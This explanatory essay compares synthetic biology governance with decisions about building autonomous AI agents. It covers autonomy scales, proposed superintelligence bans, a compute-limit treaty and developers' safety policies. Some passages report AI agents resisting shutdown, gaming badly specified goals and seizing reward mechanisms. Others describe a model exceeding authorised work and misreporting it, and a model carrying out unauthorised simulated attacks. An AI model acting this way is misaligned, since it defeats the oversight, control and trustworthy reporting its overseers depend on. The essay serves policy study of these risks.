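# Lessons from synthetic biology governance for deciding whether to create agentic AI

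## Synthetic organisms, AI agents and the decision whether to create them

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of organisms, or parts of organisms, that do not occur in nature. People in the field write new stretches of DNA, assemble standard genetic parts into working systems, and redesign existing cells to make a drug or detect a pollutant. Agentic AI systems, or AI agents, are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions themselves, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. An engineered microbe can keep growing, and an AI agent can keep working, after the person who started it stops monitoring it. In both fields, some of the people most closely involved in the work have argued that nobody should make certain organisms or AI systems.

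Biologists have faced that argument several times since the early 1970s and have responded with a voluntary pause, laboratory rules, limits on public funding and, most recently, an appeal not to build one kind of bacterium. AI developers and governments now face a similar decision with a much shorter history to draw on. The biologists' experience can guide them only if it transfers, meaning that a rule or lesson that held for one technology also holds for another.

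### How autonomous an agent is

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that companies use the word "agent" for everything from programs that answer a single prompt to customer-support systems that work through many steps. They define an agent as software that can make plans to fit its context, in settings where the same action may have different results. Adapting earlier proposals, they rank systems on five levels by how much the AI model's output, rather than the developer's code, determines what the program does.

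| Level | What the model's output determines | Who is in control | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The human | A mail program shows a summary of a long message |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The human over how each path works, the system over when it runs | A phone company's help page sends a complaint to billing or to repairs |
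| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what details | The human over what the functions do, the system over how it uses them | A calendar assistant opens a new meeting and fills in Tuesday at three |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The human over which functions exist, the system over the rest | A travel assistant searches, compares and books a weekend away with the tools its developer supplied |
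| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system then runs | The system | The travel assistant has no tool for a ferry company's site, so it writes and runs a program to buy the tickets |

The last two rows differ in how much control developers have. At every level up to the multi-step agent, developers control the code that the system can reach and can, for instance, block all contact with third parties. A system that creates and runs new code may cause a breach that its developers did not foresee.

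Autonomy can also be measured by the role left to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay in a Knight First Amendment Institute project on AI and democratic freedoms, describes five such roles and illustrates each with the same request, for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the work while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. A collaborator divides the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A consultant comments on the agent's plan and findings but does not edit them directly. An approver is involved only when the agent needs a password or approval for a consequential step. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

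The essay's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job.

These two measures can classify the same product differently. A coding agent that writes and runs programs but stops for permission before anything consequential is fully autonomous according to the table, but one level short of that when judged by the user's role. In the text of their paper, Mitchell and colleagues narrow their category to systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". A usable definition combines the two measures by calling an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code or plans and no human can constrain each step. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and most products on sale fall short of this definition.

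### What a ban could target

Few people propose banning all AI agents, which would prohibit the travel assistant as well as more alarming systems. A ban on fully autonomous agents would still allow the travel assistant, as long as its developer chose its tools and a person could stop it between steps.

Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, is another separate target because it is defined by ability rather than freedom to act. A ban on agents would not cover a superintelligent system that only answered questions, and a ban on superintelligence would not cover a mediocre agent with unrestricted internet access. The two categories overlap in a system that is both far more able than people and free of their control, which is the case that most worries people on either side. Mitchell and colleagues also separate ability from autonomy. If anyone builds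 artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, they want it built without full autonomy. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* treats the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic and holds that nobody should deploy one without being able to align and control it robustly, but this condition does not forbid building one.

Biologists faced the same difficulty with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. They had to decide whether to regulate the technique or the organisms it produced. The National Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) describes a 1987 study in which the National Research Council favored regulating the organisms. The Council concluded that organisms engineered this way posed no unique risks, and advised regulators to consider an organism's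 traits, intended use and ability to survive and spread.

### Four decisions that often go under one name

Calls to "stop" a technology can mean at least four different things.

The most severe option is a decision never to create, a prohibition with no end date set in advance. Scientists asked for this in 2024 for mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. A moratorium, or pause, is meant to end after a set time or once a stated condition is met. In 1974, molecular biologists paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could evaluate the hazards.

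Under graded containment, the work goes ahead with precautions that get stricter as the estimated hazard rises. The standard example is the four biosafety levels that American laboratories adopted in the 1980s, each with its own equipment, working practices and type of building. Another approach is to let people create something freely but limit its use. Laboratories have bred caged mosquitoes that carry a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to offspring more often than chance and so can spread through a wild population, but releasing those mosquitoes requires separate permission.

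Each of the four leaves open who decides. Under self-governance, the people doing the work set their own rules without any law compelling them, as the biologists of 1974 did. Each also leaves open who bears the burden of proof, that is, whether builders must show that the work is safe before it may start or critics must show that it is dangerous. A government can define that burden quite precisely. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), researchers who want federal money must attest in writing whether their project could make a pathogen more dangerous. If it could, they must submit a risk assessment to an independent review body before any agency funds the project.

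### The biological record in outline

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments alter pathogens so that they spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists do this to anticipate how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

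- July 1974: A group of American molecular biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues everywhere to hold off certain recombinant DNA experiments.
- February 1975: At the Asilomar conference in California, scientists agreed on principles of containment, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, built into its guidelines the next year.
- 2004: iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams build organisms from standard genetic parts, held its first contest between universities.
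- May 2010: Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute reported a living bacterial cell that ran on a genome they had synthesised chemically.
- October 2014: The US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it reviewed the risks.
- November 2018: The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos.
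- December 2024: A group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged that nobody create them unless compelling evidence of their safety emerged.
- July 2026: The US government prohibited federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and counted the creation of mirror organisms as part of it.

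The last of these is only a ban on funding. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes it as the first explicit prohibition of such work, but it does not yet cover laboratories that run entirely on private money. According to the policy, covering everyone would require new legislation.

According to the National Academies, most American rules on biological safety and security followed a crime, a laboratory accident or an outbreak. The warning about mirror bacteria stands out because nobody can yet make them. People have already built AI agents, so it is too late to decide in advance whether to create them.

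### Where AI agents stand in December 2026

People use AI agents widely and give them substantial work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users of Codex, the company's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour.

The best figures on longer work also come from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its own researchers delegated to agents. In October the agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of that rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed over the period (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Performance also varied by type of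 work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

Outside measurements show the same unevenness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the leading model's time horizon at about 12 hours of software work early in the year, with a very wide margin of error. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by late November it was about a full working week and doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These gains are clearest where a computer can check the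 answer. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own office work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none met its standard for an employee.

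AI agents already exist, unlike mirror bacteria, so it is too late to decide whether to create them at all. Developers and governments can still decide whether anyone should build agents more autonomous than existing ones, and whether to withdraw some already in use. If autonomy is a design decision, a developer can instead keep an agent in service but restore its approval steps. Biologists do not have that option with an organism they have already released.

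### Four views of the comparison

People who compare AI agents with synthetic organisms draw quite different lessons. Some conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, just as nobody should build mirror bacteria. Others take recombinant DNA as the model and want developers to build agents in steps, with stricter containment as the hazard grows. A third group focuses on who made the decisions in biology, and argues that the companies building agents should not be the ones to decide whether to create them. Sceptics of the comparison answer that the biological precedents are misleading because software differs so much from living things in how people copy, change and profit from it.

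## The case for refusing to build fully autonomous agents

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and repairing it. That method does not work if the first serious failure is permanent, as it might be with a microbe that has spread through the wild or a capable AI agent that has copied itself beyond its owner's control. People who want to rule out some AI systems altogether therefore argue for deciding before anyone builds them. Such refusal is at least possible, since biologists acted on similar reasoning when they paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and when they urged that nobody make mirror bacteria.

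*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) bases the argument for refusal on the precautionary principle. When a potential harm is extreme and its likelihood is unknown, the paper calls for evaluating the risk before taking it and avoiding experiments that could end in catastrophe. It cites gain-of-function research as a field that has already applied the principle. But caution could also mean building slowly. To justify refusal, supporters have to show that the last step to full autonomy adds more danger than value, and that people can get most of what they want from AI without it.

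### Whether rising risk is enough

Mitchell and colleagues make the most direct case against fully autonomous agents. They examine how an agent could help or harm each of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and sustainability, and how that changes across their five levels of autonomy.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that risk to people grows with the control a user gives up. When a simple program makes a factual error, a person can check and correct it. A multi-step agent builds later steps on the error, which makes it harder to find, and a fully autonomous agent may act on an entirely fictional situation that nobody can verify. Wider access also increases the risk, since an agent that can shop with a user's bank account can also empty it. Steps that each look safe may combine to cause harm, and an agent that writes code may create a process that gets around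 a safeguard. An agent that uses the same interface as its user can delete files or impersonate that person without setting off any warning.

Mitchell and colleagues compare this with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews had rushed to their stations before staff compared separate warning systems and found the error. The episode is a good argument for keeping a person between a computer's output and an irreversible act, but not against building the warning computers. Mitchell and colleagues likewise would keep semi-autonomous agents, with reliable override systems, clear limits on what each agent may do, and new methods of verifying that it cannot override human constraints.

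Benefits may rise along with risk, so rising risk alone does not justify a ban. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that greater autonomy can make an agent more helpful, efficient and relevant to its user. They say full autonomy allows complex processes to be completely automated, yet they also find "no clear benefit" in it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is more even-handed and says that autonomy amplifies both the benefits and the harms of AI.

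The comparison that matters is between the top level and the one below it. If B is the benefit and H the expected harm, a ban on full autonomy makes sense when

H(fully autonomous) − H(multi-step) > B(fully autonomous) − B(multi-step).

Mitchell and colleagues give the direction of each change but not its size, so we cannot tell from their analysis whether the inequality holds. Their better argument is that harm may jump at the highest level of autonomy, because developers no longer control which code the system can run. The added benefit at that level is often only the time saved on human approvals. This reasoning is persuasive for an agent with access to a power grid, but much weaker for one that runs its code on a sealed test machine, where the worst result may be a few wasted hours.

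The finding of no clear benefit also dates from early 2025. Agents that write and run code have since become everyday products, and programmers find them useful. But nobody has shown much benefit from removing a person's ability to stop such an agent, and the case for refusal is stronger when it is limited to that point. An agent that a person can interrupt could also provide much of what some supporters expect from full autonomy, such as helping scientists understand human intelligence or compensating for human error and irrationality.

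Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect the harm to grow sharply as agents become more capable. If people specify a goal badly, an agent may satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose, much as a company exploits a loophole in tax law. An agent may also learn a goal that matches the intended one in testing but differs from it in use. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to resist shutdown, since it cannot finish the task once it is off. An agent that seeks a reward could take over the mechanism that delivers it, then try to keep people from regaining control of that mechanism.

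These arguments apply mainly to generalist agents with human or superhuman ability. They provide little reason not to build a mediocre agent with too many permissions, which Mitchell and colleagues' ban clearly covers.

### What the proposed bans would cover

The best-known appeal for refusal, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, concerns AI's ability rather than its autonomy. The nonprofit launched it on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its more than 71,000 signatories want to prohibit anyone from developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

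Although the text uses the word "prohibition", a halt with stated conditions for ending is a moratorium. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than as a moratorium, in a comment that appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The conditions place the burden of proof on builders. But the signatories name nobody to judge when scientists agree or how much public support is enough, so the halt could last indefinitely.

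Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out how governments might enforce such a halt. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a new model will have that ability. The treaty would therefore limit the computation that goes into training, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs:

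- Below 10²² FLOP, developers could train models without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the work, and developers could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much.
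- Further training of existing models would be illegal above 10²³ FLOP.

The United States and China would lead the coalition running this system, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. Within 120 days, governments would move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors could monitor. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster could train a modest model but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

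Better algorithms would gradually defeat these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which those 16 chips could perform in about a week. The treaty would therefore also forbid research that advances AI toward superintelligence. Its drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think inspectors could verify compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and with stronger measures if those failed.

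The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a record of several years of researchers solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues also suggest waiting for agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, for strong controls on misuse, and for an internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

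The treaty would treat agents quite differently from the way Mitchell and colleagues would. Its training limits would not stop a company from letting an existing model write and run its own code, because giving that permission involves no retraining. But they would forbid a new chatbot whose training took too much computation, even if it could only answer questions.

This tolerance of existing models assumes that they cannot yet substantially automate AI development. Scher and colleagues warn that once an AI can, governments must control how people run models as well as how they train them. The assumption is getting harder to defend because OpenAI's researchers already delegate some AI development to agents.

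Lawmakers have since proposed bans. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Statement's signatories mean systems that surpass everyone. Depending on how a court read "broad range", the American bill could apply to leading models already in use and the agents that run on them, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Some of its supporters work for the companies it would restrict, and Fortune's *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill against developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it, but the government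 refused.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Ordinary agents now in use | A fully autonomous agent of modest ability | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | Agents that write and run code beyond human constraints | Allowed | Forbidden | No end stated |
| Future of Life Institute | Development of superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Scientific consensus and public support |
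| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed on an existing or small model | Proven alignment methods and international controls |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Allowed unless they meet that definition | Probably allowed | Nothing for the ban; new federal rules for a separate pause on advanced AI |

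### Technologies that people left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that contemporaries had thought inevitable. He uses the list to answer a common objection to all these proposals, that nobody can stop technological progress because if one country or company holds back, another will go ahead.

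Some of the delays lasted centuries or longer. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. Abandoned projects include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and an early Soviet version of the internet. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and gave up most of them.

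Maas argues that people underestimate this record because they remember new weapons better than unbuilt ones. Historians who notice an abandoned project may assume that it was never workable and that governments would otherwise have raced to complete it. He accepts that some projects were too expensive or impractical. In a few cases, though, governments seem to have held back because of the risks, their treaty commitments or public pressure. Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than states' self-interest would suggest.

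Maas compiled his list by looking for technologies that people had delayed or dropped, so it cannot show how often attempts at restraint succeed. Thirty successes in forty attempts would be a far better record than thirty in four thousand. Maas points out that many abandoned projects probably left no public record, which would make the list too short. He may be right, but even with a longer list, we would need to know how many attempts failed to calculate a success rate.

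French officials' conflicts of interest helped end the hovertrain, so that case offers little help to someone trying to stop a profitable technology on safety grounds. Several other technologies were only delayed. Electric cars returned, and India built a nuclear bomb. Maas thinks early investment in rival methods may have held back neural networks for decades, but they now power AI agents.

Nuclear weapons are the most relevant precedent on the list because many governments gave up something of great military value. But other countries kept their bombs, and Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ban on superintelligence would have to work better, because its supporters believe a single system built anywhere could threaten everyone.

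In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt, a Labour peer and former minister, cites other precedents: the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, and the standards that Britain set for in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the 1990s. Neither is a refusal to create something new, because armies had used chemical weapons long before the convention and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Scher and colleagues cite a closer precedent, the international ban on lasers designed to blind soldiers, but they acknowledge that its wording does not stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident.

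Maas himself expects restraint to be harder for AI. Earlier projects were easier to drop when the path to a working product was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way, or when one institution controlled the work. Companies already sell AI agents, and many laboratories compete to improve them. Public dislike has also made restraint easier in the past, and the public may now dislike AI too. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its Statement, 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. The institute was campaigning for that position, but a majority of that size would make a halt easier to defend politically.

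### An AI that predicts but does not act

Refusal would cost less if people could get the benefits of advanced AI without agents. Bengio and colleagues propose a substitute that they call Scientist AI, which would explain events and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to account for the available data. Another would answer questions by considering what each theory predicts and giving more weight to the theories that the data support:

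P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The system weights each theory's prediction by the theory's probability and adds the results. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help a patient with a fever. If the data make flu 70% likely and malaria 30% likely, and the drug works in 10% of flu cases and 90% of malaria cases, the probability that it will help is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 34%. The system would report that figure and leave the decision to the doctor.

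Bengio and colleagues expect scientists to use Scientist AI to design experiments and to research how to build more capable AI safely. It could also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit people had set.

A system that only answers questions can still influence events. A forecast that one candidate will win an election may change how people vote, and an AI could in principle learn to choose forecasts for their effects. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose asking the AI for predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They would also keep its training independent of its effects on the real world, so that it would not be rewarded for changing events. They expect the system to become safer as it grows,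 because its training has a single best solution and more computing power would bring it closer to that solution. They contrast this with evidence that current models become more prone to deception with more training. In 2025, however, Scientist AI was a research plan, and the prediction that it would become safer with scale was theoretical.

A more practical objection is that users could turn a model that only makes predictions into an agent. Someone could ask which of ten actions would be most likely to increase a company's profits, take the recommended action, report the result and ask again. A short program could repeat that cycle without a person. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the combined system would be at least a multi-step agent, even though the model itself still only made predictions. Designing experiments already comes close to this, because an experiment is an action chosen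 for the information it is likely to produce.

Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to withhold answers that could influence the world in unethical ways. This protection would work as long as the operator kept it in place, but someone with their own copy of the model could remove it. The design would still offer some safety, because an agent built this way would take its goal from its user and would be less likely to have acquired a hidden one in training. But the design would do little to stop a user with a harmful goal. To prevent people from building such agents, a government would have to regulate the software that people build around a model and the permissions they give it, as well as how developers train the model.

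## The case for building agents in steps under containment

A developer who controls an agent's permissions can grant them gradually. The agent can start on a sealed machine and get outside tools a few at a time as evidence of safe behaviour builds up. Supporters of this approach cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists ended the pause they had called the year before. About 140 people, most of them biologists, agreed that most recombinant DNA experiments should go ahead under precautions matched to each one's estimated risk.

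Their statement sorted experiments into four classes. Minimal-risk work required only wearing a lab coat, disinfecting surfaces promptly and keeping food out of the room. High-risk work required air locks, showers and negative air pressure, which keeps microbes from drifting out. The biologists also planned to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, so that the organism itself would provide a barrier. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, because no containment then available seemed good enough.

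### Matching precautions to hazard

Graded containment aims to keep expected harm below an acceptable limit as the work gets more dangerous:

expected harm = probability of escape × harm caused by an escape

Suppose one laboratory's microbe would make ten people ill if it escaped, and another's would make ten thousand ill. For both laboratories to impose the same expected harm, the second needs barriers a thousand times less likely to fail. If nobody can build barriers that good, a rule requiring equal expected harm forbids the second experiment. Graded containment can therefore include refusal, but only for the most dangerous work and only until containment improves.

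The method also lets people correct their first estimates. NIH relaxed its 1976 rules within a few years, as experiments showed less danger than biologists had feared, and human insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982. A permanent ban in 1975 would have denied patients this insulin. It would also have prevented the experiments that showed most of the work to be safe, so the ban might have stayed in place because of fears that nobody could test.

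Building agents in steps under containment depends on someone being able to estimate the hazard before each step. A laboratory that underestimates the harm a thousandfold will choose barriers a thousand times too weak. The probability of escape is also hard to estimate. The National Academies note that laboratory safety depends heavily on human and organisational error, which early quantitative models of gain-of-function risk captured poorly. The first mistake must also be small enough to recover from, and supporters of refusal doubt that this holds for the most capable agents.

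Containment for AI testing also has to be strong enough for abilities that nobody has measured yet, because a company can usually estimate what a model will do only once it exists. A biologist in 1975, by contrast, usually started with a familiar bacterium and could make a reasonable guess about what one added gene would do.

### Prudent vigilance and synthetic cells

American bioethicists defended a step-by-step approach in 2010. On the day the Venter institute reported its bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, President Obama asked the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues to examine the field. In *New Directions*, published that December, the commission recommended "prudent vigilance", in which scientists and officials assess risks and benefits before a project starts and keep assessing them afterwards. It rejected the extremes of halting the work until scientists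 had identified and removed its risks and letting it run freely until somebody showed harm.

The commission rejected a moratorium for several reasons. It did not consider the Venter team's organism to be life made from scratch, because the team had copied a natural bacterium's genome almost exactly and needed an existing cell to run it. The commission saw limited risk in the near term and no need yet for new regulations, and it thought a halt could keep researchers from developing safeguards. But it wanted a risk assessment before anyone released a synthetic organism outdoors, and it supported work on "suicide genes" that would kill an organism after an escape. Dozens of environmental and public-interest groups objected that this left too much to the industry's good behaviour, and they asked for a moratorium on release and commercial use.

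The commission's first reason applies poorly to AI. Venter's cell closely resembled a bacterium that biologists already knew, but a new AI model may have abilities its predecessor lacked. The point about safeguards applies better, because researchers cannot learn much about how agents deceive people, or how to stop them, from models too weak to deceive anyone.

By 2026 biologists were designing cells that resembled nothing in nature, and the estimates had become harder to make. According to the National Academies, many designs for synthetic cells fall between a chemical system and a living organism. Some come under chemical safety rules because the usual biosafety rules do not cover them. Scientists may know little about how long such a cell would persist outdoors, how toxic it would be or whether anyone could detect it, especially when the design is new.

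The National Academies see promise in overseeing research from start to finish, and do not treat these gaps as a reason to stop. Reviewers would first ask whether a project should proceed, then examine how scientists carry it out, and finally how they share and use the results. An equivalent for AI would include a review before training, when the developer could still decide against building the model. Most of the AI industry's own rules have focused on the later stages.

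### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which it described as loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels.

| Level | Biosafety level: what the laboratory handles | AI Safety Level, as Anthropic defined it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
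| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease, such as *Salmonella* | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, whose advice is still too unreliable to add much to a web search |
| 3 | Microbes that can spread through the air and kill, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that can act autonomously at a low level |
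| 4 | Often fatal microbes with no established treatment, such as Marburg virus | Not yet defined |

A laboratory chooses its biosafety level according to the microbe and the work it plans. Similarly, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model moved up a level when tests showed that it had a specified dangerous ability, or when Anthropic could not rule that out. Anthropic then had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and make misuse harder. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the commitment behind the levels, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

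Anthropic first applied level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone trying to make a biological weapon, but it took the stricter precautions because further testing had not ruled this out. The burden of proof was therefore on the builder.

Most of the level 3 precautions were meant to stop thieves and malicious users. The National Academies point out that the biologists at Asilomar deliberately left misuse aside and concentrated on accidents. AI developers have to contain the model, keep people from stealing it, and keep users from talking it into helping with misuse. A barrier that works for one of these problems may do nothing for the others.

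Estimating the hazard in advance proved difficult almost at once. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy and lapses from its first year. The original rules required a safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, even if the next one was six times larger in scale. Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

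Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps thresholds but no longer builds its requirements around numbered levels. Four developments call for stronger precautions:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapon.
- A model can replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to invent a new weapon of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
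- People rely heavily on AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity to pursue goals and conceal what they are doing, so that sabotage leading to a later catastrophe becomes plausible.
- AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research.

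The third threshold is the most relevant to agents because it covers their access as well as their ability. The fourth has a precise measure of speed. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, doubling the rate means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

Under the old scheme, Anthropic tried to define the precautions for the next level before a model reached it. Now it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" at each threshold that the risk is under control. Anthropic says it made this change because it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions will be enough. This amounts to admitting that one condition for graded containment is missing. An argument can account for surprises that a fixed level would not cover, but outsiders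 will find it harder to tell when a developer has broken the rules.

OpenAI also sets thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so OpenAI needed stronger safeguards to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the precautions by stage, with sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections when the public does.

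OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes moving some of the assessment earlier. It calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model would already partly exist by then, but its developer could stop before making it more capable. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those aviation and nuclear engineers produce. OpenAI concedes that AI developers will struggle to be as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

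### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a company's own standards can stop a product. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether it stayed within the work users had authorised, and the other concerned how it reported what it had done. An agent that fails both is especially hard to supervise, because it may exceed its instructions and then mislead the person checking.

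The decision had a commercial cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) noted that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He credited the company with restraint and rejected the suspicion that it was only seeking publicity.

The case is a limited precedent for deciding whether to create an agent, because OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it declined to release it. OpenAI also planned to develop later versions from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was also a low standard for comparison. Jackson cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, already on the market, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The model often seemed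 to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Building agents in steps under containment requires enough time between steps to test one model and prepare for the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers are running out of that time. He wants companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up.

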